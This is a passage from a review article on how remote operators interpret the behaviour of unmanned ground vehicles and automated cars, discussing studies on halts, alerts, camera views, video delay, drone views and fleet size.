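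Measuring that time separately was useful because an operator who takes over a stuck vehicle must first understand how it got stuck. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite an average of 161 seconds for the whole intervention, from another study by the same team. In a follow-up analysis, *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) concluded that one person could feasibly control two such vehicles in either terrain, though keeping that person aware of a vehicle during other work remained a problem.

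In *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, Schipani gives detailed intervention counts from US Army trials, probably the same ones. The vehicle was the XUV, a 1.6-tonne experimental machine with five cameras. Its operators intervened 48 times in 177 missions on arid ground in Utah, about once every four missions, and 177 times in 181 missions in wooded country in Pennsylvania, about once per mission. The operators, two civilian technicians, rated their workload in the woods at 2.4 out of 10 while the vehicle drove itself and 7.75 while they were intervening.

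The operators normally followed the vehicle on a screen showing a map, its speed and position, and data from its navigation sensors. The vehicle could request help, for instance after it had backed up three times and still had no good way past an obstacle. The operator could then open a video screen and steer with a joystick. The test rules allowed operators to intervene only under about 15 defined conditions. An operator who wrongly expected trouble outside those conditions had to leave the vehicle alone, and the mistake would not appear in the count. The figures fairly measure how often the XUV needed help under those rules, but we can learn little from them about how well anyone could predict its next move.

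The counts come from one prototype and should not be generalized to current vehicles. In 2025, American soldiers tested the ULTRA, an autonomous off-road vehicle made by Overland AI. Its top speed is 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype*, while the XUV trials limited speed to 36 km/h. At those speeds, the ULTRA covers about 110 metres in seven seconds and the XUV covers 70.

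Interfaces have changed too. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* relays the company's statement that soldiers learned within hours to plan missions and assign tasks to several vehicles. That is an advance on one technician with a joystick, but assigning tasks to a vehicle is a different skill from predicting how it will carry them out.

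### When a correct reading is likely

An operator has a good chance of correctly interpreting a vehicle's behavior if the video shows what the software is reacting to. When a tree trunk is lying across the track, for example, seeing it explains a stop better than anything the operator could infer from the stop alone. But people may accept any visible object that could explain the stop, even if it isn't the actual cause.

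*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an experienced safety driver who misread why a real self-driving car kept stopping on a closed course. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. A display linked to the car's planner indicated that the planner had matched the scene to "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong, but the only evidence that the car was reacting to an imaginary vehicle is the display, whose labels were often wrong in earlier tests on recorded driving.

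At another spot, the driver thought the car was stopping for a passenger drop-off zone. The display pointed to parked cars instead, and when the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again. In a third test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the planner had ignored the cyclist and a separate set of safety rules had stopped the car. Someone watching the video would have predicted the stop correctly but misunderstood the reason for it, and could not have discovered the mistake from the video.

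Other people also found the driver's mistaken explanations convincing. Kenny and colleagues described the three situations to 120 people online. Those who received only a generic explanation of the car's behaviour rated their agreement with the driver's original view at 5.46 on average, compared with 3.37 among those who received the display's explanation. A visible cause is therefore strong evidence only when no other cause is plausible, or when the operator knows from experience that the software reacts to such things.

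A vehicle's next move is also easier to predict when it has few options. On a narrow bridge, a UGV can only go on, stop or back up, so an operator who sees it still rolling forward can be fairly sure it will keep going. Among scattered trees, it could pass on either side of each one, so a few seconds of video fit many paths. Quintanar and colleagues' viewers had only three answers to choose from, which partly explains why they usually got the direction right once a car had started to move across. Having few options helps less with predicting when a vehicle will move. Shen and colleagues' viewers knew that the car could only keep its lane or change it, but they still could not say accurately when it would change lanes.

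Operators predict a vehicle's behaviour more accurately when it is familiar. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a review of remote driving over rough ground, notes that experienced operators tend to be better at predicting how a robot will interact with terrain. But what they have learned can stop applying when conditions change. In the Pennsylvania woods, the XUV needed 110 interventions on the course that planners had rated easier and 67 on the harder one. Schipani attributes the unexpected difficulty to bad weather, which had changed the ground. An operator who had learned how the vehicle behaved on the easier-rated course in dry conditions would have expected far less trouble.

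Viewing time matters most when an operator joins late. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) collects 523 hazardous driving scenes. The median time in these scenes from the first warning sign to a collision or near-collision was about 2.9 seconds, and only 1.5 seconds passed after the danger itself came into view. An operator who starts watching at the first sign has less than half of the seven seconds that Lu and colleagues' viewers needed just to place the surrounding cars. One who has followed the vehicle for the previous minute already knows most of the scene and can focus on what has changed.

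## Why is a stopped or hesitating vehicle hard to read?

A stopped vehicle looks much the same to its operator whatever the cause. It may be waiting for an order, computing a new route, avoiding ground that its software rates as risky, or broken. Operators therefore tend to judge a stop by how long it lasts. Duration is a useful but weak clue, and operators who rely on it often intervene when the vehicle would soon have moved again.

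### One behaviour with many causes

Some of the ambiguity comes from how engineers make vehicles safe. When a robotaxi's software cannot safely continue, the standard fallback is to slow down, pull over, stop and switch on the hazard lights. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of vehicles stopping in awkward places. In Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as a planned response to severe weather. In San Francisco, about ten stopped in traffic lanes at once and could not move. A front camera would have shown little to distinguish the planned stops from the breakdowns.

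Off-road software can produce the same uncertainty. Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*, describe a program that checks a vehicle's planned path for soft soil and steep slopes. In their simulation it works as follows:

- The vehicle slows to 2 metres per second as soon as its sensors detect risky ground anywhere in range, even if its path goes nowhere near it.
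- The program draws a margin around the risky ground, wide enough for the vehicle to turn away. If the path crosses the margin, the planner looks for another path while the vehicle creeps forward.
- If the planner finds a path in time, the vehicle follows it at the same low speed. If not, the vehicle halts on the last ground the program has accepted as safe.

The time allowed depends on the distance left. A vehicle 6 metres from the margin, moving at 2 metres per second, has three seconds, minus the time its computer and controls need to respond.

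An operator who sees this vehicle slow down cannot tell from its speed whether it is passing near soft ground or about to run out of acceptable paths. The picture may not help either, because moisture can weaken soil without changing how it looks. A halt is easier to interpret, but only for an operator who knows the design. It means the vehicle has no acceptable path and needs a different planner, permission to reverse, or a human driver. In a vehicle that normally stops to plan, the same halt would only require the operator to wait.

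People who can see the whole vehicle also have trouble reading it. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars and named this "the halting problem" (University of Copenhagen, 2023). Other drivers could not tell whether a stopped car was giving way to them, and sometimes it moved off just as they did.

*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes similar confusion around cleaning robots at an airport. One robot halted in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They stopped too, waited a few seconds and walked round it. The robot then set off across the mother's new path, and she had to pull her child along to get clear. Another robot drove up to a café queue, stopped and wiggled slightly from side to side while the customers stared at it and made room. Through a forward camera, a remote operator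 would see a wiggle like that only as the picture swinging slightly each way. The software might be switching between two routes, or the vehicle might be trying to free itself.

### Judging a halt by the clock

Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed two expert operators who had each supervised teams of real ground robots searching a test course. One said he had no direct way of knowing about a motor fault until he checked that robot and saw that it had not moved. He added that the robots take time to plan, so slow progress did not necessarily mean a fault.

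Engineers also use elapsed time to judge whether a robot is stuck. In a field test of a search robot, *WildOS* (2026) has the safety operator take over if the robot gets no closer to its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius. The rule is meant to distinguish a robot going back and forth uselessly from one making a deliberate detour. It is sensible for a test, but a vehicle waiting more than a minute for an order would also meet it.

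The earlier example of 100 halts on forest tracks, of which 90 end without help and 10 do not, shows what a time limit can achieve. Suppose that 50 vehicles set off again within 10 seconds, 80 within 30 seconds and all 90 within a minute. An operator who intervenes after 10 seconds acts 50 times, 40 of them unnecessarily. Waiting 30 seconds reduces the unnecessary interventions to 10, and waiting a minute eliminates them, but the 10 vehicles in trouble then stand still for a full minute, which could be too long in a place where an enemy may find them.

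To choose a better time limit, the operator must know how long harmless halts usually last, and weather or a software update may change how long they last. No limit helps if harmless halts and faults last equally long.

### Bogg and Birrell's monitoring experiment

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, measured how people respond to halts when they have a timer and some information from the vehicle. Twenty-four participants acted as remote monitors for simulated automated cars driving around Coventry, England. Each participant did four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars, watching recorded videos of the cars side by side on a 50-inch screen. When a car seemed stuck or had stopped driving itself, the participant assigned it to an imaginary second operator, so nobody had to drive.

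Each car's part of the screen contained four sources of information:

- the forward video
- a timer showing how long the car had been stationary
- a text message with the reason for the stop, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and a request for help if the car needed it
- a coloured border, which was green for "not stopped", amber for a stop that the car estimated was probably temporary, and red for one that might be permanent.

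Stops lasted about 20 seconds on average. Most were distractors, which needed no intervention. About once every ten minutes, each car also had a "call dilemma", a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to act. In some of these the car asked for help. In others it stayed put after the lights turned green, was blocked at a junction, or stopped without giving a reason.

Participants were more likely to intervene in longer stops. The correlation between a stop's length and the percentage chance of an intervention was 0.828, which means that length accounted statistically for about 69 per cent of the variation between stops. The unnecessary interventions were spread as follows:

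| Reason for the stop | Share of unnecessary interventions | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

Passenger stops were the longest and the hardest to follow. Participants could see a red light or a queue of cars ahead, but the forward camera did not show whether a passenger had finished getting out. Several participants mentioned this and suggested a camera inside the car or further messages. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of a long stop from the effect of a poorly explained stop. It also does not give the chance of an unnecessary intervention at each kind of stop, because that depends on how many stops of each kind there were.

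The correlation may also arise because longer stops give people more time to intervene. Someone with a constant 1 per cent chance of intervening in each second would do so in 11 per cent of 12-second stops and 36 per cent of 45-second ones, without becoming any more worried. Bogg and Birrell do not say whether the correlation included the call dilemmas, which averaged 51 seconds and were meant to attract interventions. Including them would strengthen it. To establish that a long wait itself makes people keener to act, researchers would need to show that the chance of intervening in each second rises as the stop goes on.

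### What creates the pressure to act?

Bogg and Birrell believe it does rise, and offer two psychological explanations. One is action bias, a preference for doing something over watching. The other is the Zeigarnik effect, which in their account leaves people bothered by an unfinished event until somebody resolves it.

The second explanation has weak support. The Zeigarnik effect is a claim about memory, that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled 38 publications on it and found no such advantage. People recalled interrupted tasks 0.99 times as often as completed ones. They did return to interrupted tasks about 67 per cent of the time when they had the chance, which is closer to a pressure to act, but they were resuming their own tasks, and someone watching a halted car has no task to resume.

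As a stop went on without further information, one participant increasingly suspected a malfunction rather than a deliberate stop. That is a reasonable inference when most harmless stops are short. It leads to unnecessary interventions if the operator misjudges how long harmless stops last, or if the stakes make it worth checking on a vehicle that is probably fine. Researchers could distinguish this inference from a bias by telling operators how often stops of each length end without help. If operators still intervened when they knew that nearly all such stops were harmless, and waiting had little downside, inference alone would not explain it.

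The task may also have contributed, because participants had been asked to find cars in trouble and had nothing else to do. The main report on the experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), found that participants watching only three cars tended to micro-manage them.

Expert operators also feel pressure to intervene. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators said he felt more need to intervene on a day when robot troubles had put him in a bad mood. The other recalled an earlier run in a cave where operators who lacked confidence in the robots had taken control and made them roll over, damaging the hardware. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, an unnecessary intervention had no consequences because the second operator was imaginary.

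### The missing alert

The amber border came on once a car had been stationary for 10 seconds. Bogg and Birrell expected it to help people notice cars in trouble, so they tested what happened without it. In each trial, they altered one car's last stop so that it lasted much longer than 10 seconds but the border did not come on. Half of these stops were call dilemmas and half were distractors.

Participants intervened more often without the alert, both in the call dilemmas (p = 0.004) and in distractors of similar length (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. The alert had evidently discouraged participants from intervening, whether or not the car needed help.

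The instructions help explain this. The researchers thought of amber as a warning, but they told participants it meant the car expected to move again soon. Amber came on because 10 seconds had passed, which participants could already see on the timer, not because the car had assessed its situation. It reassured them without adding information, which made them less likely to help in the call dilemmas.

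It is less certain that removing reassurance is what raised the interventions. Each car's altered stop came last, when participants had been watching for most of the 15 minutes. They may have been tired, or more ready to act because they had already seen several cars get stuck. Each participant also saw only two altered call dilemmas and two altered distractors, so their intervention rate for each kind could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

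A more serious difficulty is that the unchanged border contradicted the video and the timer, rather than just leaving information out. Green meant "not stopped", but the video and the timer showed that the car had stopped. Participants had also seen the border change in about two-thirds of stops. They might reasonably have concluded that the car had failed to detect that it was stationary, and called for help because the display seemed faulty. An experiment could test this by comparing the green border with a neutral grey one and placing the altered stops at random points in the trial.

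### Should an uncertain vehicle stay silent?

The text messages had a larger effect than either the timer or the border. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a car sent a request for help, and 6 per cent of the time when it did not.

These figures measure how often participants agreed with the car's message, not how often the message or the participant was right. If a car was stuck but had not requested help, a participant who left it alone would count as a success in the 94 per cent. Somebody who never intervened would score 100 per cent on this measure. The results show that people will follow what a vehicle reports about its own state, which is desirable only if the report is accurate.

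Bogg and Birrell conclude that a vehicle should confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. Operators would then relax during harmless halts and look more closely when no confirmation came. The idea has some logic. If a vehicle correctly confirms 81 of 90 harmless halts and wrongly confirms 1 of 10 that need help, 18 halts go unconfirmed, and 9 of those need help. An unconfirmed halt therefore has a 50 per cent chance of needing help, compared with 10 per cent for all halts.

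However, that only works if confirmations reliably arrive. If the data link loses 30 per cent of them, about 43 halts will be silent, and only about 9 of those will need help. An operator who intervenes at every silent halt will be wrong nearly four times in five. A supply vehicle in a forest may well have such a link. Its operator could not tell whether the software was uncertain or a confirmation had been lost, and would not know what, if anything, the software was uncertain about.

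The experiment did not really test the advice, because the altered stops changed the border but not the text. The results point towards a simpler policy. People responded to 92 per cent of explicit requests, so a vehicle that detects its own uncertainty can report it in a message, and stay silent only when it cannot send anything. Confirmations also need care, because even the uninformative amber border made participants less likely to help.

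### Experience and the timing of interventions

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with experts, which Bogg and Birrell did not do. Its 27 participants, from Monash University and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, supervised a simulated tracked robot that explored tunnels by itself. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced, based on what participants reported about their background.

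Everyone watched the same four recorded runs, so differences in timing could not come from the robot's behavior. In one run it got stuck in a narrow tunnel, in another at a dead end, and in a third near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the fourth, it skipped an unexplored tunnel and went back along one it had already covered. Participants could intervene once in each run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

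They timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds at the planned point of failure. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until closer to that moment. Partial eta squared compares the variation linked to one factor with that variation plus whatever the analysis leaves unexplained. It was 0.10 for expertise and 0.31 for the choice of run, so the situation mattered more than the person's experience. The analysis appears to treat all 108 decisions as independent, although each person made four, which probably makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

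Participants' explanations fit the pattern. Novices reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. One novice later thought they should have intervened even sooner. An experienced participant regretted not waiting longer, because the robot would probably have corrected itself. An intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved its problem in that time. All three considered how much time had passed, but the experienced and intermediate participants also had some idea of what the robot could do in that time.

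The 10-second baseline came from the person who designed the runs, so intervening close to it does not prove good timing. The distance the robot covered afterwards is better evidence. It covered significantly more ground after interventions by experienced and intermediate participants than after interventions by novices or when left alone. Novices' interventions produced no significant improvement over leaving the robot alone, and some made matters worse. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 people gave a rating.

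Waiting longer may not have caused the better exploration, because experienced participants also placed better waypoints. They pointed the robot away from the trouble, whereas novices and intermediates sometimes sent it straight back into the narrow tunnel. The researchers could separate the effects of timing and waypoint placement by simulating novices' waypoints at the times when experienced participants intervened, and experienced participants' waypoints at the times when novices did. The result is also only a tentative guide to how experts behave on a real mission, because the experienced group had just five people and each run allowed only one intervention.

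These participants had more information than the forest-track operator, because their screen showed a three-dimensional map, the robot's planned path and its status as well as the front and rear camera views. Novices intervened early even though they could see the planned path. We cannot tell from the study whether experienced operators would be as patient with only a video feed, because part of their skill may be in reading the map.

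Robinson and colleagues' two operators, who each had about 100 runs on a system from the same organisation, described learning to wait. After watching the robots complete whole missions alone, one decided to leave them alone unless he had a clear reason to intervene. The robots still did better when an operator could intervene, finding 90 of 96 hidden objects compared with 81 when working alone. The operators drove the robots directly for only about two minutes per half-hour mission, and more often redirected them to other areas.

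### Letting the robot ask

Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice a problem. All but two said they would help if it asked, and those two had no preference. The researchers report that novices were especially keen on requests and experienced people were more willing to act unprompted, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

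If a vehicle's software detects the problem that stopped it, the vehicle can request help, and the operator may not have to guess why it stopped. Software could probably detect a motor fault, and Robinson and colleagues' operator wanted an alert for one. It is harder to detect a mistake like the one in Jiang and colleagues' run, where the robot ignored an unexplored tunnel. The robot was still moving and following its plan, so nothing obvious would have triggered a request, and only a few participants noticed the mistake.

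## How do the camera view, delay and number of vehicles affect the reading?

Most viewers in the experiments so far had a clear, continuous picture of one vehicle or robot. An operator in the field usually sees less, because the camera covers a narrow strip of ground, the data link delays and damages the picture, and the operator must also watch other vehicles. These constraints hide different parts of the vehicle's intent.

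### A single forward camera

*Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) compares watching a remote robot's video to looking through a soda straw or a keyhole. For example, if a camera is mounted 1.2 metres above flat ground and points level, with a view 60 degrees wide and 40 degrees high, the nearest ground it shows is 3.3 metres ahead, where the view is 3.8 metres across. The operator can never see the ground beside the wheels.

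The camera's limited view mainly hides the path. When a vehicle on a forest track turns sharply right, the camera does not show the gap it is heading for until the turn is under way. An operator may correctly expect the vehicle to go round an obstacle and still not know whether there is room. The camera also does not show the vehicle's own size. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field test of camera, bird's-eye and mixed views on full-size vehicles, includes a task in which operators must stop at a marked line, which depends on judging where the front of the vehicle ends.

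Another reason slope is hard to see is that the camera is bolted to the vehicle and tilts with it, so the ground under the vehicle looks much the same in the picture whether it is level or steep. A visible horizon would show the tilt, but forests usually hide it. Drivers sitting in a vehicle normally sense slope and speed partly through their bodies, so *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends that tests of remote drivers ask specifically about both. *PATH* (2026), a paper on off-road remote driving, adds that the recent history of a vehicle's speed, roll and pitch contains information that a single picture lacks.

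The operator cannot always see the reason for a manoeuvre on the screen. A vehicle may slow down because its sensors register a sideways tilt, while the screen shows an ordinary piece of track. *Tele-Traversability* describes the general problem that robot and operator can disagree about whether ground is passable, because the robot uses sensors on the spot and the operator relies on incomplete and delayed pictures. Either may be wrong, as the software was about the grass on the forest track.

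Adding camera views does not always help. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people watching driving videos had worse situation awareness when they also had a rear view. In another of her experiments, people watching 360-degree video made choices faster and more accurately with a headset than with an ordinary screen. How a system presents the extra view evidently matters, as well as how much the view covers.

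Conventional displays put video, map and robot position in separate windows, so the operator has to combine them mentally, often rotating one to match another. Nielsen and colleagues put all three into one three-dimensional scene. Obstacles detected by the robot's range sensors rise from a virtual floor around a scale model of the robot, which the operator sees from slightly above and behind. The live video appears on a panel in front of the model, oriented to match the camera's direction.

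In one experiment, people used both kinds of display to drive a robot along set routes. Thirty-two drove a simulated robot through mazes, and another eight drove a real one around cardboard boxes in a laboratory more than 700 metres away.

| Robot and measure | Separate windows | Combined scene |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: average time | 249 seconds | 212 seconds |
| Simulated: collisions | 237 | 30 |
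| Real: average time | 553 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Real: collisions | 83 | 6 |

These are large gains, and they fit the idea that the drivers had lacked a view of the robot's sides. However, participants drove a known route, so they had no vehicle intent to read. The floors were also flat. A display that draws the world as blocks on a level floor would not show a bank or a soft verge.

The combined scene might also help a supervisor notice the software's mistakes, though the experiment did not test this. If the video shows tall grass where the scene has a solid block, the software may have mistaken the grass for an obstacle.

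### Delay and damaged video

Video arrives late because the vehicle has to compress it, the network has to carry it, and the operator's computer has to decode it. If the video is half a second late, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second is 2.5 metres beyond where the picture shows it. With the camera described above, the nearest visible ground looks 3.3 metres away but is only 0.8 metres away. If the operator then takes a second to react, and the command to stop takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the vehicle travels 8.5 metres between the moment shown in the picture and the moment it starts to brake.

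Delay mainly hides what the vehicle is doing now. The operator may see a vehicle heading for a branch and send a correction after it has already begun to steer away. A steady delay does not change how long a halt appears to last, because the beginning and end arrive equally late, but a varying delay can. If the delay grows from 0.5 to 3 seconds during a 10-second halt, the vehicle appears stationary for 12.5 seconds, and an operator who judges halts by their length has more reason to suspect a fault.

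Nielsen and colleagues' display compensated for delay by moving the model robot through the virtual scene as soon as the driver gave a command. This works for remote driving because the operator's computer already has the driver's commands. Under supervised autonomy, the commands come from software on the vehicle, so the display could show a turn in advance only if the vehicle had already sent its plan.

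The video's frame rate also limits what an operator can read. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels half a metre between frames at ten frames per second, and 2.5 metres at two. At the lower rate, the operator may miss small movements, so a vehicle that edges forward and back as it switches between two routes can look stationary.

Video compression removes fine detail, which may include the reason for a manoeuvre. The vehicle's software uses data directly from the onboard sensors, so it can react to a strand of wire that is blurred into the undergrowth in the operator's video. Compressed video also usually contains only the changes between frames, so lost data can spoil the image until the next complete frame arrives.

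If the video feed freezes, a moving vehicle appears to have halted. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres during a three-second freeze. An operator with only the video may start timing a halt that is not happening, and could take over a vehicle that is driving normally. A speed reading with its own time stamp would show whether the vehicle had stopped, provided the reading still reached the operator.

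In *Human Decision Making Performance in Degraded Network Video Conditions*, Chan, Ivanic and Bowman (2010) studied how damaged video affects what people notice and how confident they are. Participants played an analyst supporting a convoy. They watched clips of about ten seconds, which had lost between 0 and 25 per cent of their data packets, and looked for one thing in each: the number of vehicles, the number of people, a police car, a blue pickup, or suspicious activity. They then rated their confidence in the answer and the picture quality. Nine soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, took an hour-long version of the test, while nine staff of the US Army Research Laboratory and seven Army reservists took a 15-minute version.

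Confidence generally fell as the loss of data increased. The researchers' fitted curve for the Fort Dix ratings drops from 0.66 with no loss to about 0.39 at 25 per cent loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy followed a different pattern. At low levels of loss the soldiers were more accurate than they were confident, and their accuracy and confidence matched only at about 20 per cent loss. In the other two groups, accuracy was worst with undamaged video and best at 10 per cent loss.

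Missing data is very unlikely to have helped anyone see. The researchers always showed the most damaged clip first and the cleanest last, so tiredness or harder clips at the end could explain the odd result. The groups were also small, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

The kind of question also made a difference. The soldiers reported far less suspicious activity once loss reached 10 per cent, and with poor video they were more confident than their reporting of such activity justified. People can count vehicles in a blurred picture, but they need much more detail to spot disturbed soil, which the briefing listed as one sign of a roadside bomb. Reading a UGV through a bad link may be similar. The operator can still see that it has turned left, and may feel reasonably sure of what it is doing, without seeing the soft ground it turned to avoid.

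Chan and colleagues also estimated that performance dropped below a link capacity of roughly 800 kilobits per second. That figure should not become a specification for UGVs, because it combines the soldiers' results with picture-quality ratings from a separate group of ten people and is based on one video stream that needed about 1,000 kilobits per second. A different compression method or a more detailed scene would change the threshold.

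### What video adds to instruments

When a link has limited capacity, designers have to decide how much of it to give to video. Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, examined this question for an autonomous crop sprayer. Seventeen participants watched two screens. One played recordings from four cameras on a small tractor and its sprayer, and the other showed a map of the field and gauges. In trials of about two minutes, half of them without video, participants marked each fault they noticed, such as a blocked nozzle, the wrong speed or a low tank.

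Participants were correct 93.3 per cent of the time with gauges alone and 84.2 per cent with gauges and video. Accuracy fell most on the small gauges, for things like fuel level and engine temperature, from 84.9 per cent without video to 71.9 per cent with it. The cameras could not show those faults, so participants probably made more errors because they were looking at the video instead of the gauges.

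Some faults appeared only in the video while the gauges read normal, as they might if a sensor failed. Participants missed most of them.

| Fault visible only in the video | Detected |
|---|---|
| Blocked nozzle | 35.3% |
| Wrong speed | 27% |
| Spray boom at the wrong height | 2.7% |
| Tractor off its path | 0% |

The last row matters most for reading intent. Participants could see where the tractor was going through two cameras, one facing forward and one showing the whole sprayer. To notice a deviation, they also had to know the tractor's planned route, which video alone does not show.

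Yet all the participants wanted a supervisor to have the video, although 82.4 per cent wanted it only on demand. About three-quarters felt that it improved their understanding of the machine. But over the experiment, the share of time participants spent looking at it fell from about half to 30 per cent.

The comparison favoured the gauges because the experimenter had chosen the faults in advance and given nearly every one a gauge with a red zone or an icon that turned red, so participants did not have to work out what a reading meant. A field is also far more orderly than a forest, and no trial included a problem the designers had not foreseen, such as a person lying in the crop. For a UGV operator, instruments are probably better than video for monitoring speed, tilt and deviation from a planned path, but video is still necessary for problems that no sensor was built to detect.

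### A second view from a drone

A drone flying ahead of a UGV can show ground that the vehicle's own camera has not reached. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested what happens when the two views disagree. The 33 participants, 27 of whom had no military experience, watched simulated supply runs. The UGV's view filled most of the screen, with the drone's view and a map beside it. The drone flew about ten seconds ahead, or about 50 metres at a speed of 5 metres per second.

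Each participant did two missions. In one, the software made every decision and the participant could only watch. In the other, the UGV stopped at a narrow passage and the participant chose whether to let it continue or take over. The screen also showed a still picture from the drone's earlier pass. In the conflicting trials, the drone's picture showed a truck or fallen logs blocking the way, while the UGV's camera showed a clear passage.

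Participants took over in 42 of the 132 trials in which the two views conflicted (31.8 per cent) and in 10 of the 132 in which both showed a clear way (7.6 per cent). Each person made four decisions of each kind. The passage was clear every time, so all of these takeovers were unnecessary. Decisions took 3.6 seconds on average. Conflict between the views did not lengthen them significantly, but times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a modest slowdown.

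The drone's picture had suggested a false reason for the halt. The two pictures were compatible, because they were taken at different times and the truck could have driven off in between. Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was. Two thought that the drone was following the UGV, although the researchers had told them the opposite. If it had been following, its picture would have been the more recent one, and taking over would have been sensible. One participant asked for the screen to show the time difference, and Andersson and Othman include such an indicator in their design guidelines.

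In the truck trials where the views agreed, the drone's still picture did not appear, so the conflict was not the only difference between these trials and the conflicting ones. The experiment also included some trials with a real obstacle for variety, but the analysis left them out. The results therefore show the harm done by an outdated drone picture, but not how often an accurate one would have helped someone take over in time. Only three participants would have preferred to do without the drone view, and the most common reason for keeping it was being able to plan ahead.

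Being asked to decide, rather than only watching, made participants feel more responsible for the outcome (an average of 3.85 versus 2.94 out of 7). Their mental workload did not change significantly. They rated the system as less reliable when it asked for decisions (4.66 versus 5.15 out of 7), although a request for help could equally be a sign of a careful vehicle.

### Several vehicles at once

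Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, they vary partly because most studies mixed watching the vehicles with helping them, and helping can take any amount of time. That is why Bogg and Birrell's participants only watched the cars.

Of the four fleet sizes, from three cars to nine, participants had the best situation awareness with five and monitored best with five to seven. According to the published abstract, people could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance. However, Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), a press release about the same study, reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so nine is at best a doubtful upper limit.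 The press release gives an average response time of 13 seconds.

All the videos shared one screen, so each picture was smaller in trials with more cars. Some of the difficulty with nine cars may have come from the size of the pictures rather than the number of cars, and a wall of screens might produce a different limit.

With more vehicles, two are also more likely to need attention at the same time. In the experiment, the long stops designed to tempt participants to act took up about 8.5 per cent of each car's time. If the stops had occurred independently, two or more would have overlapped about 2 per cent of the time with three cars, 6 per cent with five and 17 per cent with nine.

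Even when nothing goes wrong, an operator who switches to another vehicle needs time to find the right picture, recall that vehicle's task, take in the scene and understand what the vehicle has been doing. In the motorway experiments described earlier, people needed about seven seconds just to work out where the surrounding cars were. At seven seconds per vehicle, a round of five vehicles takes 35 seconds, so each goes unwatched for 28 seconds at a time. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers 140 metres in that time. With nine vehicles, the gap is 56 seconds, or 280 metres.

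During those gaps, the operator misses the vehicle's recent path. The maze viewers could infer the dot's likely goal from its recent path when its latest moves did not reveal it. The goal is the easiest part of the intent to know with one vehicle, but an operator supervising several similar vehicles on similar ground might even lose track of that by confusing which one is carrying what to whom.

Operators also have to remember to check a vehicle's condition. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports a series of studies with expert operators. Drone crews in that project once had to check the aircraft's health repeatedly while flying the mission, comparing the readings by hand with the manufacturer's checklist. The procedure relied heavily on memory, and the researchers identified it as the main trap for the operators' attention. Their modified display marked faults in orange and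 red.

An operator leaves the other vehicles unwatched for much longer when helping one vehicle than when passing it on. The average intervention in the early off-road trials lasted 161 seconds, during which another vehicle moving at 5 metres per second would cover about 800 metres. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* points out that how a control centre assigns new requests to someone already handling one will affect that person's workload. *Introducing ROADS* relays the question of how many extra people a centre needs when an operator of several vehicles takes one over. It could need as many as one for each remaining vehicle.

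*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports commercial proposals for one operator to supervise more than 30 vehicles, and argues that fragmented attention and unreliable links reduce an operator's ability to intervene in time. Checking 30 vehicles once, at seven seconds each, would take three and a half minutes. The operator could not follow what any of them was doing and would have to rely on requests for help, which would not protect against mistakes the software had not detected.

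## How can trust fail to match the vehicle, and how is the mismatch measured?

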